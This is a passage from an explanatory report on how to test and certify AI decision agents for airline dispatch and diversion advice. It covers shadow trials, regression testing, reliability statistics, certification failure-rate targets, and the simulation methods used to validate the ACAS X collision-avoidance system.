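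Testers can pool airports that share a problem, such as coastal fog, mountain winds or a single runway. They should leave any combination of airport and weather with too few cases out of the operating domain until they have more, because good results on summer storms in Florida are very little evidence that an agent can handle freezing rain in Chicago.

### From shadow use to a limited trial

Shadow use can't show what dispatchers do with the advice, so the next step is a limited trial in which a few of them see it. Castagna recommends starting with narrow, lower-risk uses and expanding only as a tool performs well in real flying. The trial could begin with short domestic flights that have generous fuel and several good alternates, during hours when a second dispatcher is free to check.

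The dispatcher would see the agent's advice on a random selection of flights. On the rest, the agent would run with its advice hidden. A blind panel could then compare the final decisions in the two groups. When the advice is visible, the dispatcher should record a provisional decision before reading it, so that reviewers can tell whether bad advice changed a good decision.

The airline should write the stopping rules before the trial begins, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a result. One case of any of the following should be enough:

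- The agent presents a plan as acceptable when it breaks a fuel, runway or alternate-airport rule.
- It relies on expired weather or a cancelled notice without a warning.
- A dispatcher abandons a sound decision for unsafe advice.

If disagreements rise, the operator should pause the trial and find the cause, which may be a broken feed, unfamiliar weather or a new group of dispatchers. The operator should also investigate an unusual fall, because the dispatchers may have stopped thinking independently. Much of the logging should continue after the trial, partly because regulators may require an operator to monitor the system in service.

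### When something changes

Trial results apply to the system that was tested, and replacing its model with a newer one can make the system worse. In the FRAMe tests without retrieval or the coach, OpenAI's o4-mini produced a valid plan 84.4% of the time, while the newer GPT-5.4 did so only 37.3% of the time. Tabrizian and colleagues attribute this to weaker instruction-following on problems with tight geometric limits.

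Testers can limit the work of retesting with a regression set, a fixed collection of cases that they rerun after every change. Experts have already agreed on the acceptable answers for each case, so a program can do most of the marking.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Errors on cases the old model got right | The whole set, then a short period of shadow use |
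| Edited instructions | The same | The whole set |
| Revised manual | The search finds the old page or misses a new exception | Cases that depend on the revised pages, plus a sample of the rest |
| Changed weather feed | Different units, later delivery or missing fields | Decoding checks and cases with late or missing data, then both feeds side by side |

The total score isn't enough to choose between two versions. Suppose the old version passes 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one passes 955. The new version may have fixed 25 old errors and introduced 20 new ones. If one of the 20 is the jammed-slats case from the diversion adviser, the airline may prefer to keep the old version. Experts need to review only the 45 changed results, which takes a day or two, instead of all 1,000.

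The set should include every serious error from earlier tests, cases just on either side of a limit, and ordinary flights on which the agent should raise no alarm. It also becomes less useful over time, because developers who see the same cases after every change will start to fit the system to them, even without meaning to. Testers should therefore keep part of the set hidden and add new cases from each season's shadow use.

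### What one company has published

Jeppesen ForeFlight's recent products show how much of this evidence a buyer can now expect. Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026) announced the first three agents for Airflow, its AI platform for aviation, in October. Trip Trading helps crew members exchange trips, Target Mastery builds crew schedules, and Augmented Ops Control ranks ways to recover from a disruption and attaches its reasoning. Of the three, Augmented Ops Control is the closest to a dispatcher's weather decision. Daleo (2026), in *Jeppesen Brings AI Agents to ForeFlight*, reports that the company plans hundreds more agents and contrasts them with generic AI that sounds confident but is often wrong.

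The company's case rests largely on its data. When it introduced Airflow in July, Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026) claimed that "every output inherits that regulatory provenance". Good data help, but an agent can still misapply them, as in the alternate-airport example. The company also promises a "why-trail" that gives the inputs, the alternatives and the uncertainty behind each recommendation. That would make expert review much easier, but it wouldn't establish that the reasoning is sound, since models in AeroCopilotBench produced plausible reasons for dangerous actions.

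Neither announcement gives an error rate, a comparison with controllers' own decisions, or results from a replay or a shadow trial. The company is looking for airlines to join a co-development phase before a broader release in early 2027, and those airlines would be in a good position to ask for all three. Each would also need to test its own configuration, because one customer's results may not apply to another. Airflow can work with different models, airlines can add their own agents, and each airline chooses how much to automate.

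More is public about the design of ClearNOTAMs, which the company released in July. NOTAMs are heavily abbreviated official notices of runway closures, broken equipment and other hazards, and ClearNOTAMs rewrites each one in plain English. According to AVweb's *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs*, automated checks evaluate every summary, and the pilot gets only the original text if a summary fails or isn't ready. This is a sensible fallback. A user can also report a suspected error, which restores the original for that user and alerts the company's reviewers, but other pilots may keep seeing the faulty summary until the reviewers act.

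The company's descriptions differ on whether the original text appears with the summary. Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026) told visitors to the AirVenture air show that the feature "always shows the original source data alongside the summary". But in Jeppesen ForeFlight's *ForeFlight’s Newest Feature ClearNOTAMs Brings Clarity to Critical Flight Information* (2026), the summary is the primary text and the original appears only after a tap, which a pilot in a hurry may skip. ForeFlight's *ClearNOTAMS* adds that the model discards "long number strings that add bloat without clarity". This may be harmless if the numbers are a crane's coordinates, but not if they are the hours of a runway closure.

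The company cites pilots with early access, who said they spent much less time on the notices and felt more confident that they had understood them. It gives no error rate, and confidence is a poor substitute for one, because a fluent but wrong summary would also make a pilot feel confident. Even if only 1 summary in 1,000 were seriously wrong, about 6% of briefings with 60 notices would include a serious error. A better trial would have pilots answer questions about a flight using either the summaries or the original notices, with a few wrong summaries mixed in.

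AIN's *AI in Business Aviation* (2026) reports that Matt Liotta of FlyExclusive, a charter airline, told a November panel that AI might be right 99.99% of the time but never 100%, and that some aviation tasks require 100%. For those tasks, he would have the AI call an ordinary program and work with the result. He also said that people check the AI's answers carefully at first, then "get a little bit lazy because it's always right". A short trial could easily end before dispatchers became less careful.

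Jeff Reis of MyFlight Advisor told the same panel that he uses a support vector model, an older statistical method that learns a boundary between two groups of past cases, to decide whether a flight should go. It is much easier to test than a language model because the same numbers always produce the same answer. It can still be wrong about the weather, so it would need the same replay and year of shadow use before a dispatcher relied on it.

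## How much testing a rare failure requires

A year of shadow use at the airline in the earlier example would produce about 3,650 real weather decisions. If the agent made no dangerous errors in any of them, whether that was good enough would depend on how rare such errors have to be and how much a clean record can establish about future errors.

### Target rates for aircraft systems

For large aircraft, regulators set the acceptable frequency of a failure according to its severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance on section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules, uses these classes:

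| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too busy to be relied on, or a few people seriously or fatally hurt | 1 in 10 million |
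| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The figure for minor failures is a reference value that manufacturers don't have to demonstrate. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which also reproduces the European version of 25.1309, has the same classes and essentially the same rates. European regulators have used the hazardous class since the 1980s, and the US added it in August 2024 with the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

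The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators put the rate of serious accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That gave a limit of 1 in 10 million for all systems together. Adding up the risk from every system was impractical, so the regulators assumed a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each one a hundredth of the limit. EASA acknowledges that the number was chosen "arbitrarily". The FAA warns that meeting the numerical target is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. In addition, no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is.

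These targets apply to equipment installed on the aircraft, so they don't automatically cover a dispatch tool on the ground or an app on the captain's tablet. A developer could still use them to argue that an adviser adds no more risk than regulators accept from the aircraft's own systems.

Manufacturers don't normally test complex software to prove that it meets these rates. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of such systems may be impossible, and lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, which means planned checks of the requirements, the design and the finished product. The checks are stricter when the possible consequences of a failure are worse. A learned model can't go through all of these checks, so the argument that an AI agent is safe has to rely more on testing than it would for ordinary avionics.

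### What a clean record establishes

Suppose an agent gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* tests without a dangerous answer is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* tests without a dangerous answer, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. This means that an agent with a higher failure probability would have produced at least one dangerous answer in at least 95% of such test programmes. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this agent's failure probability is below that limit.

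To support a claimed failure rate of one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 clean tests. The 3,650 clean choices from shadow use would support a claim of about 1 in 1,200, but only if they were independent. For a rate of one in a billion per hour, testers need 3 billion clean hours, which would take one test rig about 340,000 years and a thousand rigs about 340 years.

A single dangerous answer in *n* tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so a claim of one in a thousand would need about 4,700 tests. If the developers fix the error, they have a new system, and strictly they should restart the count.

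The agent's failure rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 28,000 demands.

Yuan and colleagues ran each model 219 times in AeroCopilotBench, three times on each of 73 tasks. Every model had at least one unsafe run, but even if a model had none, its true rate of unsafe runs could still be as high as 1.4%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. That bound treats all 219 runs as independent, although a model that has learned a procedure incorrectly will probably repeat the mistake in every run of the same task. If only the 73 tasks count as independent, the bound is about 4%. The tasks are variations on 12 types of emergency, and if only those types count as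 independent, the bound is about 22%. Gemini-3.5-flash had one unsafe run, which gives a bound of about 2.2% if all 219 runs count as independent.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 argued that nobody can demonstrate the highest reliability targets for software by testing. The first came from two NASA engineers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered each way of getting the evidence and rejected it. Their argument runs as follows:

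1. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start, but the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably, so it makes sense to speak of a probability of failure per input.
2. Life-critical systems need a failure probability of roughly 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours.
3. Direct testing takes too long. If the limit is one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the average wait for a first failure is 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, it is 114 years.
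4. Extrapolating from past repairs takes too long as well. Butler and Finelli used data on six programs whose failure rates had dropped as programmers removed bugs. Assuming that the trend continued, finding the last bug that had to go would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.
5. Redundancy would solve the problem if separately written programs failed independently. If three programs each failed once in a million runs and decided by majority vote, the vote would fail about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.
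6. Testing can't establish independence at very low failure rates. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

The fifth premise is the easiest to dispute, because one experiment can't show that every set of programs shares its faults. But the argument still holds if some sets do and no practical test can identify them. The language models in AeroCopilotBench also shared mistakes.

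Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a long run without failures. Suppose the person starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another year. Its chance of failing in the next ten hours is about 1 in 900, far from one in a billion. A feasible amount of testing can lead the person to believe in one in a billion only if they almost believed it beforehand. That belief would have to come from other evidence, such as the quality of the development process or experience with similar systems, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could be strong enough.

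Both papers showed that testing can't identify extremely reliable software in advance, not that such software doesn't exist. Airliners have flown with life-critical software for decades, and the FAA keeps the Concorde-era numbers because safety in service has been acceptable. This record is good evidence for the whole approach, which combines fail-safe design, strict development and numerical analysis. It is much weaker evidence for a component that can't go through the same development process.

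Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs, which matters for decision agents. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so even a tiny failure probability per input adds up quickly. A system that receives one input a month can have a much higher failure probability per input and still meet the same hourly target. If each test of such a system takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at the one-in-a-billion level falls from more than a million years to 16 days.

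They considered such systems outside the scope of their paper and pointed out that somebody still has to decide whether each answer is right. For a diversion adviser, judging the answers would probably take far longer than running the test. Human judges will also miss some dangerous answers. If they miss one in five, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* tests with no recorded failures rises from 3/*n* to about 3.75/*n*.

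### Evidence from outside the tests

The simplest reply to these arguments is that testers usually start with some view of the system's reliability, since they may know how it was built and how similar systems have performed. Conservative Bayesian inference uses such knowledge without overstating it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which no expert can honestly supply. The conservative method requires only one or two statements that experts can defend, and uses the least favourable assumptions for the rest.

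Suppose the developers want to claim that an adviser gives dangerous answers in at most 1% of demands. Before testing, reviewers are 80% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above 1%. The odds in favour of the claim start at 4 to 1, and after *n* clean tests they are:

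4 × (0.9999 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes 157 clean tests instead of about 300. That reduction is useful, but the same reasoning helps little with a failure rate of one in a billion. If the reviewers were 80% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100 billion per hour, they would still need about 1.6 billion clean hours.

The number of tests also depends heavily on the evidence behind the 80%. Reviewers who began with 95% confidence would need no tests, while those who began with 50% would need 296, almost as many as without the prior evidence. For a language model, the record of an earlier version is weak support, since FRAMe's flight planning got much worse with a newer model. A developer who uses this method should therefore show how the number of tests changes with the starting confidence.

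A simple backup can lower the reliability that tests of the agent must demonstrate. An ordinary program could check the runway length for every airport that the diversion adviser recommends, and block Alder in the jammed-slats case. Suppose the adviser gives a dangerous answer on 1% of demands, and reviewers are 99% sure that the checker has no fault that would let one through. Even if a faulty checker missed every dangerous answer, the chance that one reached the captain would be at most 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the reviewers' doubt about the checker is unrelated to how often the adviser goes wrong. It doesn't require the two programs to fail independently on each demand, an assumption that Butler and Finelli attacked.

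The checker has to be simple for anyone to be 99% sure of it. A second language model would not be simple enough. Johnson and Butler similarly argue in *Design for Validation* that a whole system's reliability is tractable to analyze only when few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. But a simple checker catches only the dangers someone has written a rule for. It can compare a runway's length with a landing distance, but it can't easily weigh Birch against Cedar.

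Developers can also claim lower reliability for the agent, which may be enough if emergencies are rare and the crew catches most of its errors. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

### A budget for the diversion adviser

The FAA already reasons this way about protection systems. The required reliability of a fire-suppression system in the cargo hold, for example, depends on how often cargo fires happen. For the diversion adviser, the corresponding formula is:

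hazardous outcomes per hour = demands per hour × share of dangerous answers × share of those that the crew misses

Suppose a dangerous answer that the crew accepts always leads to a hazardous outcome, so the limit is 1 in 10 million flight hours. The crew needs the adviser once every 10,000 hours and fails to notice one dangerous answer in ten. The adviser may then give a dangerous answer in this share of demands:

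0.0000001 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.1) = 0.01, or 1%

About 300 clean tests would support that claim. If the crew misses half the dangerous answers, the limit falls to 0.2%, and testers need about 1,500. Other assumptions change the result much more:

| Limit per flight hour | One demand every | Dangerous answers the crew misses | Dangerous answers allowed | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 10,000 hours | 1 in 10 | 1% | 300 |
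| 1 in 10 million | 10,000 hours | half | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10,000 hours | all | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 hours | 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 hours | 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

The fourth row shows what happens if pilots like the adviser and start using it for ordinary weather as well as emergencies. The hazard limit stays the same, but the adviser has a hundred times as many chances to cause harm. An airline that approved it for rare use would therefore have to monitor how often crews consult it.

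The last row may be the most realistic. An aircraft landing at Alder could run off the end of the runway, and if two people died, the FAA would class the outcome as catastrophic. Some overruns injure nobody, so the developer might argue for a limit between the two classes. It would need evidence, because the choice of class alone changes the number of tests by a factor of 100.

If an expert needs half an hour to judge each case, 300 cases take 150 hours and 30,000 take 15,000 hours, or about nine years of one person's work. An airline or a small company could manage 300 cases, but 30,000 would need automatic scoring, or simulations that concentrate on the most dangerous situations.

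### What could make the budget wrong

The tests have to resemble the demands that crews will face, in roughly the same proportions. Suppose 5% of real demands involve two failures at once, and the adviser always gives a dangerous answer to these. If the test set contains none of them, the adviser could pass all 300 tests and still give a dangerous answer to 5% of real demands, five times the limit.

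Three hundred versions of the jammed-slats case with slightly different winds would not be enough either. They might all depend on whether the adviser retrieves the right landing table, which would make them closer to one test than to 300. If testers include extra difficult cases and weight the results, the simple 3/*n* bound no longer applies.

The budget also multiplies the adviser's error rate by the crew's miss rate, which is safe only if the miss rate applies to the errors the adviser makes. Suppose the adviser gives dangerous answers on 1% of demands. Half of these errors are obvious, and the crew always catches them. The other half are plausible, and the crew misses one in five, so the average miss rate is 10%. If the developers then eliminate all the obvious errors, the adviser's error rate falls to 0.5%, but the crew misses 20% of the errors that remain. Dangerous errors therefore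 still reach the operation on 0.1% of demands. Using the old 10% miss rate would give 0.05%, wrongly implying that the risk had halved.

The crew's miss rate is the hardest number to obtain. The FAA doesn't currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. Under its guidance, specialists judge whether the crew will recognise a problem and can deal with it without excessive workload. If they judge that both are true, the analysis may assume that the crew deals with the problem. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. An adviser's budget that assumes a 10% crew miss rate therefore goes beyond accepted certification practice, and a regulator might refuse to give credit for it.

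Testers can measure how often pilots miss a particular adviser's errors by giving them wrong advice in a simulator, but a small trial leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 3 of 30 crews accept a dangerous answer, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as about 24% at 95% confidence. If the error budget uses 24% instead of 10%, the adviser may err in only about 0.4% of demands, and the number of error-free tests required rises from 300 to about 720. The combined claim still has only 90% confidence, because the bounds on the miss rate and the adviser's error rate each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

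## Searching for rare failures in simulation: the ACAS X collision-avoidance system

When a claim about an agent needs 30,000 tests without a failure, testers can simulate the cases and concentrate on the dangerous ones. A well-documented example is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft is about to come too close. It succeeds TCAS, which airliners have carried since the 1990s. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) puts the current rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours, so nobody could compare the two systems by waiting for accidents.

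### How the decision table works

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It extends both aircraft's paths in a straight line, and if they come too close, it picks the gentlest manoeuvre that restores enough height between them. The rules have become so entangled that even a small change needs extensive analysis. ACAS X replaces them with a large table of numbers, which a computer works out in advance:

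1. Five variables describe the situation: the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the two are no longer separated horizontally, and the previous advisory (the instruction to the pilot).
2. A probability model predicts the next moment. It allows for random changes in the other aircraft's vertical speed and for pilots who respond late.
3. The designers give each outcome a cost. A near-collision costs a great deal, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory costs a little.
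4. The computer starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. For every situation it calculates the expected cost of each advisory, using the costs it has already found for the situations that could follow. This method is called dynamic programming.

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near-collision and 10 for issuing an advisory. In one situation, doing nothing leads to a near-collision 3% of the time and climbing leads to one 0.5% of the time. The expected penalty is 30 for doing nothing and 5 + 10 = 15 for advising a climb, so the system advises a climb. If the chances were 1% and 0.1%, the expected penalties would be 10 and 11, and the system would issue no advisory.

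*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the table may need to cover as many as 10 million situations, but a desktop computer can fill it in about ten minutes. In flight, the system doesn't know exactly where the other aircraft is, so once a second it makes a weighted list of the likely positions, averages each advisory's penalties over them, and picks the advisory with the lowest average penalty.

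Some of the results surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, if two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and still some way apart, it can be best to wait, because it isn't yet clear which will end up higher.

The table is best only under the designers' model of the traffic and the penalties they chose. An early version issued 38% more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, because the model did not include such approaches.

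### Encounter models and the risk ratio

To test the table, developers needed realistic encounters, meaning the minute or so in which two aircraft pass close to each other. They had recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, but near-collisions are too rare for such recordings to give a reliable estimate of how often they occur. So they also used an encounter model, a statistical model fitted to radar data that generates new encounters. One part draws the starting positions and speeds, and another draws the changes from moment to moment. The model has to preserve the links between variables, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) trace a series of such models, built from datasets ranging from fewer than 2,000 encounters to 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites.

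A near-collision has an exact definition: the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same time. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The main measure of safety is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system ÷ probability without it

If a set of simulated encounters produced 500 near-collisions without the system and 24 with it, the risk ratio would be 24 ÷ 500 = 0.048. Some of those 24 might not have happened if the pilots had received no advice. Analysts therefore report this induced risk separately from the unresolved risk, which comes from near-collisions the system failed to prevent. The same split would be useful for a diversion adviser, since a bad recommendation to a crew that would have chosen well is worse than no help.

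The table below gives published results. The 2009 values are estimates cited by Katz and colleagues. The 2018 values come from Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), *Adaptive Stress Testing*, and the 2022 values come from EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022).

| Year | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | TCAS on one aircraft, against no system | Risk ratio about 0.125 |
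| 2009 | TCAS on both aircraft, with pilots complying, against no system | Risk ratio about 0.016 |
| 2012 | TCAS and an early ACAS X, each against no system | Risk ratios 0.090 and 0.048 |
| 2018 | ACAS X against TCAS, on three sets of encounters | Near-collisions 17%, 20% and 54% less likely |
| 2022 | ACAS X against TCAS in Europe, with pilots complying | Safety benefit of 16% to 24% |
| 2022 | The same, with one pilot ignoring the advisory | Safety benefit of about 47% |

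The figures from different years aren't directly comparable, because the encounters and the equipment differ. Even in the 2018 row, which compares the same two programs on three sets of encounters, the improvement ranged from 17% to 54%. The highest figure came from the smallest set, which concentrates on one known safety problem. Publishing only that figure would have made the new system look much better than it would be in ordinary traffic.

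EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. It could do this because it simulated only the encounters, which last about 70 seconds each, and skipped the hours when no other aircraft is near. For the safety results, it generated only pairs of aircraft that would pass within 500 feet horizontally.

EUROCONTROL looked for measures on which ACAS X was worse than TCAS and found some. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, for example, TCAS was slightly more effective when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. ACAS X also gave no advisory in 15% of very close encounters, compared with 3% for TCAS, although the safety simulations suggested that this did no harm. EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting ACAS X, partly because it cut the number of advisories by about 60%.

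The 30 billion simulated hours are only as realistic as the model that generated them. That model used 12 million hours of European radar data, nearly all from 2015 and 2016. The earlier European models were more than a decade old, and airliners had since started to fly higher and at more varied speeds. EUROCONTROL therefore wants the system monitored throughout its service life.

The simulations also covered the decision logic much more thoroughly than the part that tracks other aircraft, which had only tens of thousands of flight hours of testing. Two recent faults in TCAS equipment were in tracking and took more than a year to find and fix. The equivalent parts of a diversion adviser are its document search and its weather feed, which may get less testing than the model.

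### Flight tests and a published standard

Flight tests could not have established the risk ratio. During development, the ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters, all designed to keep the aircraft safely apart. The team used these flights to check whether the simulator matched reality and to let pilots comment on the alerts, and also found several performance problems. Airline pilots later flew with the system across the United States for nine months, and the developers adjusted the early traffic alerts and the tracking as a result.

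RTCA, the US standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The standard includes the decision logic as computer code, so all manufacturers start from the same logic. EUROCAE (2023) publishes the European counterpart, which also describes the algorithms. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* set its international provisions to apply from 3 November 2022. EASA later proposed letting aeroplanes in Europe carry either ACAS X or the older TCAS II, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) amended the EU's rules on collision avoidance. The EU amendment came more than a decade after the 2012 prototype, although the system has a narrow task and its logic doesn't change between releases.

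### Importance sampling

Even with an encounter model, a simulator that draws cases at their natural frequency spends nearly all its time on harmless ones. If a failure has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 runs will probably produce none. Importance sampling makes the dangerous cases more common in the test and then corrects for having done so:

estimated probability = (1/*n*) × sum of the weights of the failed runs

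weight of a run = its natural probability ÷ the probability with which the testers drew it

Suppose the testers draw cases so that the failure appears in 1% of runs. In 10,000 runs they see about 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0001, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million, the true rate. With 100 failures, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Without importance sampling, they would need 100 million runs to see as many failures.

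The weights can be wrong in two ways. The first is an error in the natural probability. If the failure occurs five times in a million but its probability in the encounter model is one in a million, every weight is a fifth of what it should be, and so is the estimate. More runs will not reveal the error, because the results will only converge more closely on the wrong number.

The second problem arises when testers concentrate on one route to failure and neglect another. Suppose the failure above has a second cause with a natural probability of four in a million, so the true total is five in a million. The testers didn't think of this cause, and it appears in only one of every 100,000 runs they draw. In about 90% of campaigns of 10,000 runs, it won't appear at all, and the testers will estimate the total at one in a million. If it appears once, that run has a weight of 0.000004 ÷ 0.00001 =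 0.4, and the estimate jumps to 41 in a million, about eight times the true total. Although the estimates would average out to the true total over many campaigns, almost any single estimate would be far off.

A sudden jump in the estimate caused by one heavily weighted run is therefore a warning that the estimate may be unreliable, so testers should report the largest weights alongside it. They can also adjust the sampling in rounds, moving it towards the cases that came closest to failing, but this may still miss a cause of failure unlike anything in the early rounds.

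### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling works best when testers already know roughly where the failures are. Adaptive stress testing looks for them. Lee and colleagues developed it into a search for the likeliest path to a failure and applied it to prototypes of ACAS X while the system was still in development. They ran the prototype as a sealed program inside a simulator, with models of the sensors, the pilots and the aircraft. The search went as follows:

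1. The simulator places two aircraft on courses that could bring them close together.
2. At each step, a search algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as a turn or a change in a pilot's intended climb. It does this by choosing the starting number for the simulator's random number generator. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the simulator was too complicated to control every part directly.
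3. Each step adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability to the score, so an unlikely manoeuvre costs more than a likely one.
4. At the end, a near-collision earns a bonus. If there was none, the algorithm subtracts the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, so a closer miss scores better.
5. The algorithm repeats this up to 2,000 times for each starting position, trying more variations on the paths that scored well while still exploring new ones. It keeps the best path, which engineers can replay exactly.

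Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A path that needs three manoeuvres, each with a chance of 1 in 100, has a probability of one in a million, so the search would rank it below a path that needs only one manoeuvre with a chance of 1 in 1,000. Without this part of the score, the search would mostly find absurd cases, such as a pilot who dives at another aircraft at the last moment.

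Lee and colleagues found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. Ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. Most of the two-aircraft cases combined several causes. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so a pilot the system had told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, one aircraft turned hard while the other was descending fast, or a pilot briefly flew the wrong way before obeying.

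The most useful discovery was a failure involving three aircraft, which a test with two would never have shown. ACAS X units coordinate in pairs, each sending the other a message not to climb or not to descend. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and all three got the same instruction, so none gained vertical separation from the others. The development team already knew this could happen and was working on it.

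The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. Some of the 28 exposed a design trade-off. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids needless advisories but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast.

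### Finding failures and counting them

None of these figures is a failure rate. The 18% comes from encounters that the researchers started in positions likely to lead to trouble and the algorithm then steered towards failure. The scores rank paths but don't give their probabilities. The 39 failures against 28 are weak evidence that ACAS X is safer, and the large simulations with weighted encounters are much stronger evidence that it is.

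Finding no failures doesn't establish safety either. For the 82 two-aircraft positions where the algorithm found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether one was impossible or the search had missed it. They also assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search couldn't find failures caused by a noisy signal or a crew that ignored the advisory.

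The second assumption matters because crews sometimes disobey. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed its TCAS advisory and the other followed a controller's conflicting instruction. Reversing the advisory to the complying crew would have prevented the collision, but TCAS did not do so.

The two methods work well in sequence. A search finds a new kind of failure, engineers decide whether to fix it, and importance sampling estimates how often the remaining cases would occur. The estimate should come from new runs because the search selects the worst paths it can find.

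### What a proof covers

Formal verification goes further than either method because it proves that a property holds for every combination of heights, speeds and times in a stated range, including those that no simulation sampled. Researchers have applied it to models of the ACAS X logic and to neural networks that compress the decision table to save memory. Katz and colleagues give an example of a property that can be checked this way: if both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below, the network always advises going up.

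The proof depends on its assumptions. Lee and colleagues note that exhaustive methods struggle with large systems, so researchers often simplify the model or check only part of the software. A proof about the network also doesn't cover a tracker that reports the wrong height. And because the proof verifies only that the network meets a requirement, someone still has to decide whether climbing is the right requirement.

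In a diversion adviser, the small programs around the language model are the parts best suited to proof. For example, an engineer could prove that the runway checker never passes an airport whose runway is shorter than the calculated landing distance. There is no comparable way to write "gives sound advice" as a formula that covers every possible question.

### What carries over to an agent that reads text

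ACAS X has several features that make these methods work, and a diversion adviser has each of them only in part.

| | ACAS X | Diversion adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Five variables for a climb or descent | Flight data, manuals, notices, forecasts and the pilot's own words |
| Output | One of a short list of advisories | Any airport, with reasons and warnings |
| Bad outcome | Closer than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally | Partly measurable, partly a matter of expert judgement |
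| Natural frequencies | Millions of hours of radar data | Good records of weather and fuel, few of combined failures |
| Time to the outcome | Under a minute | Up to an hour or more |

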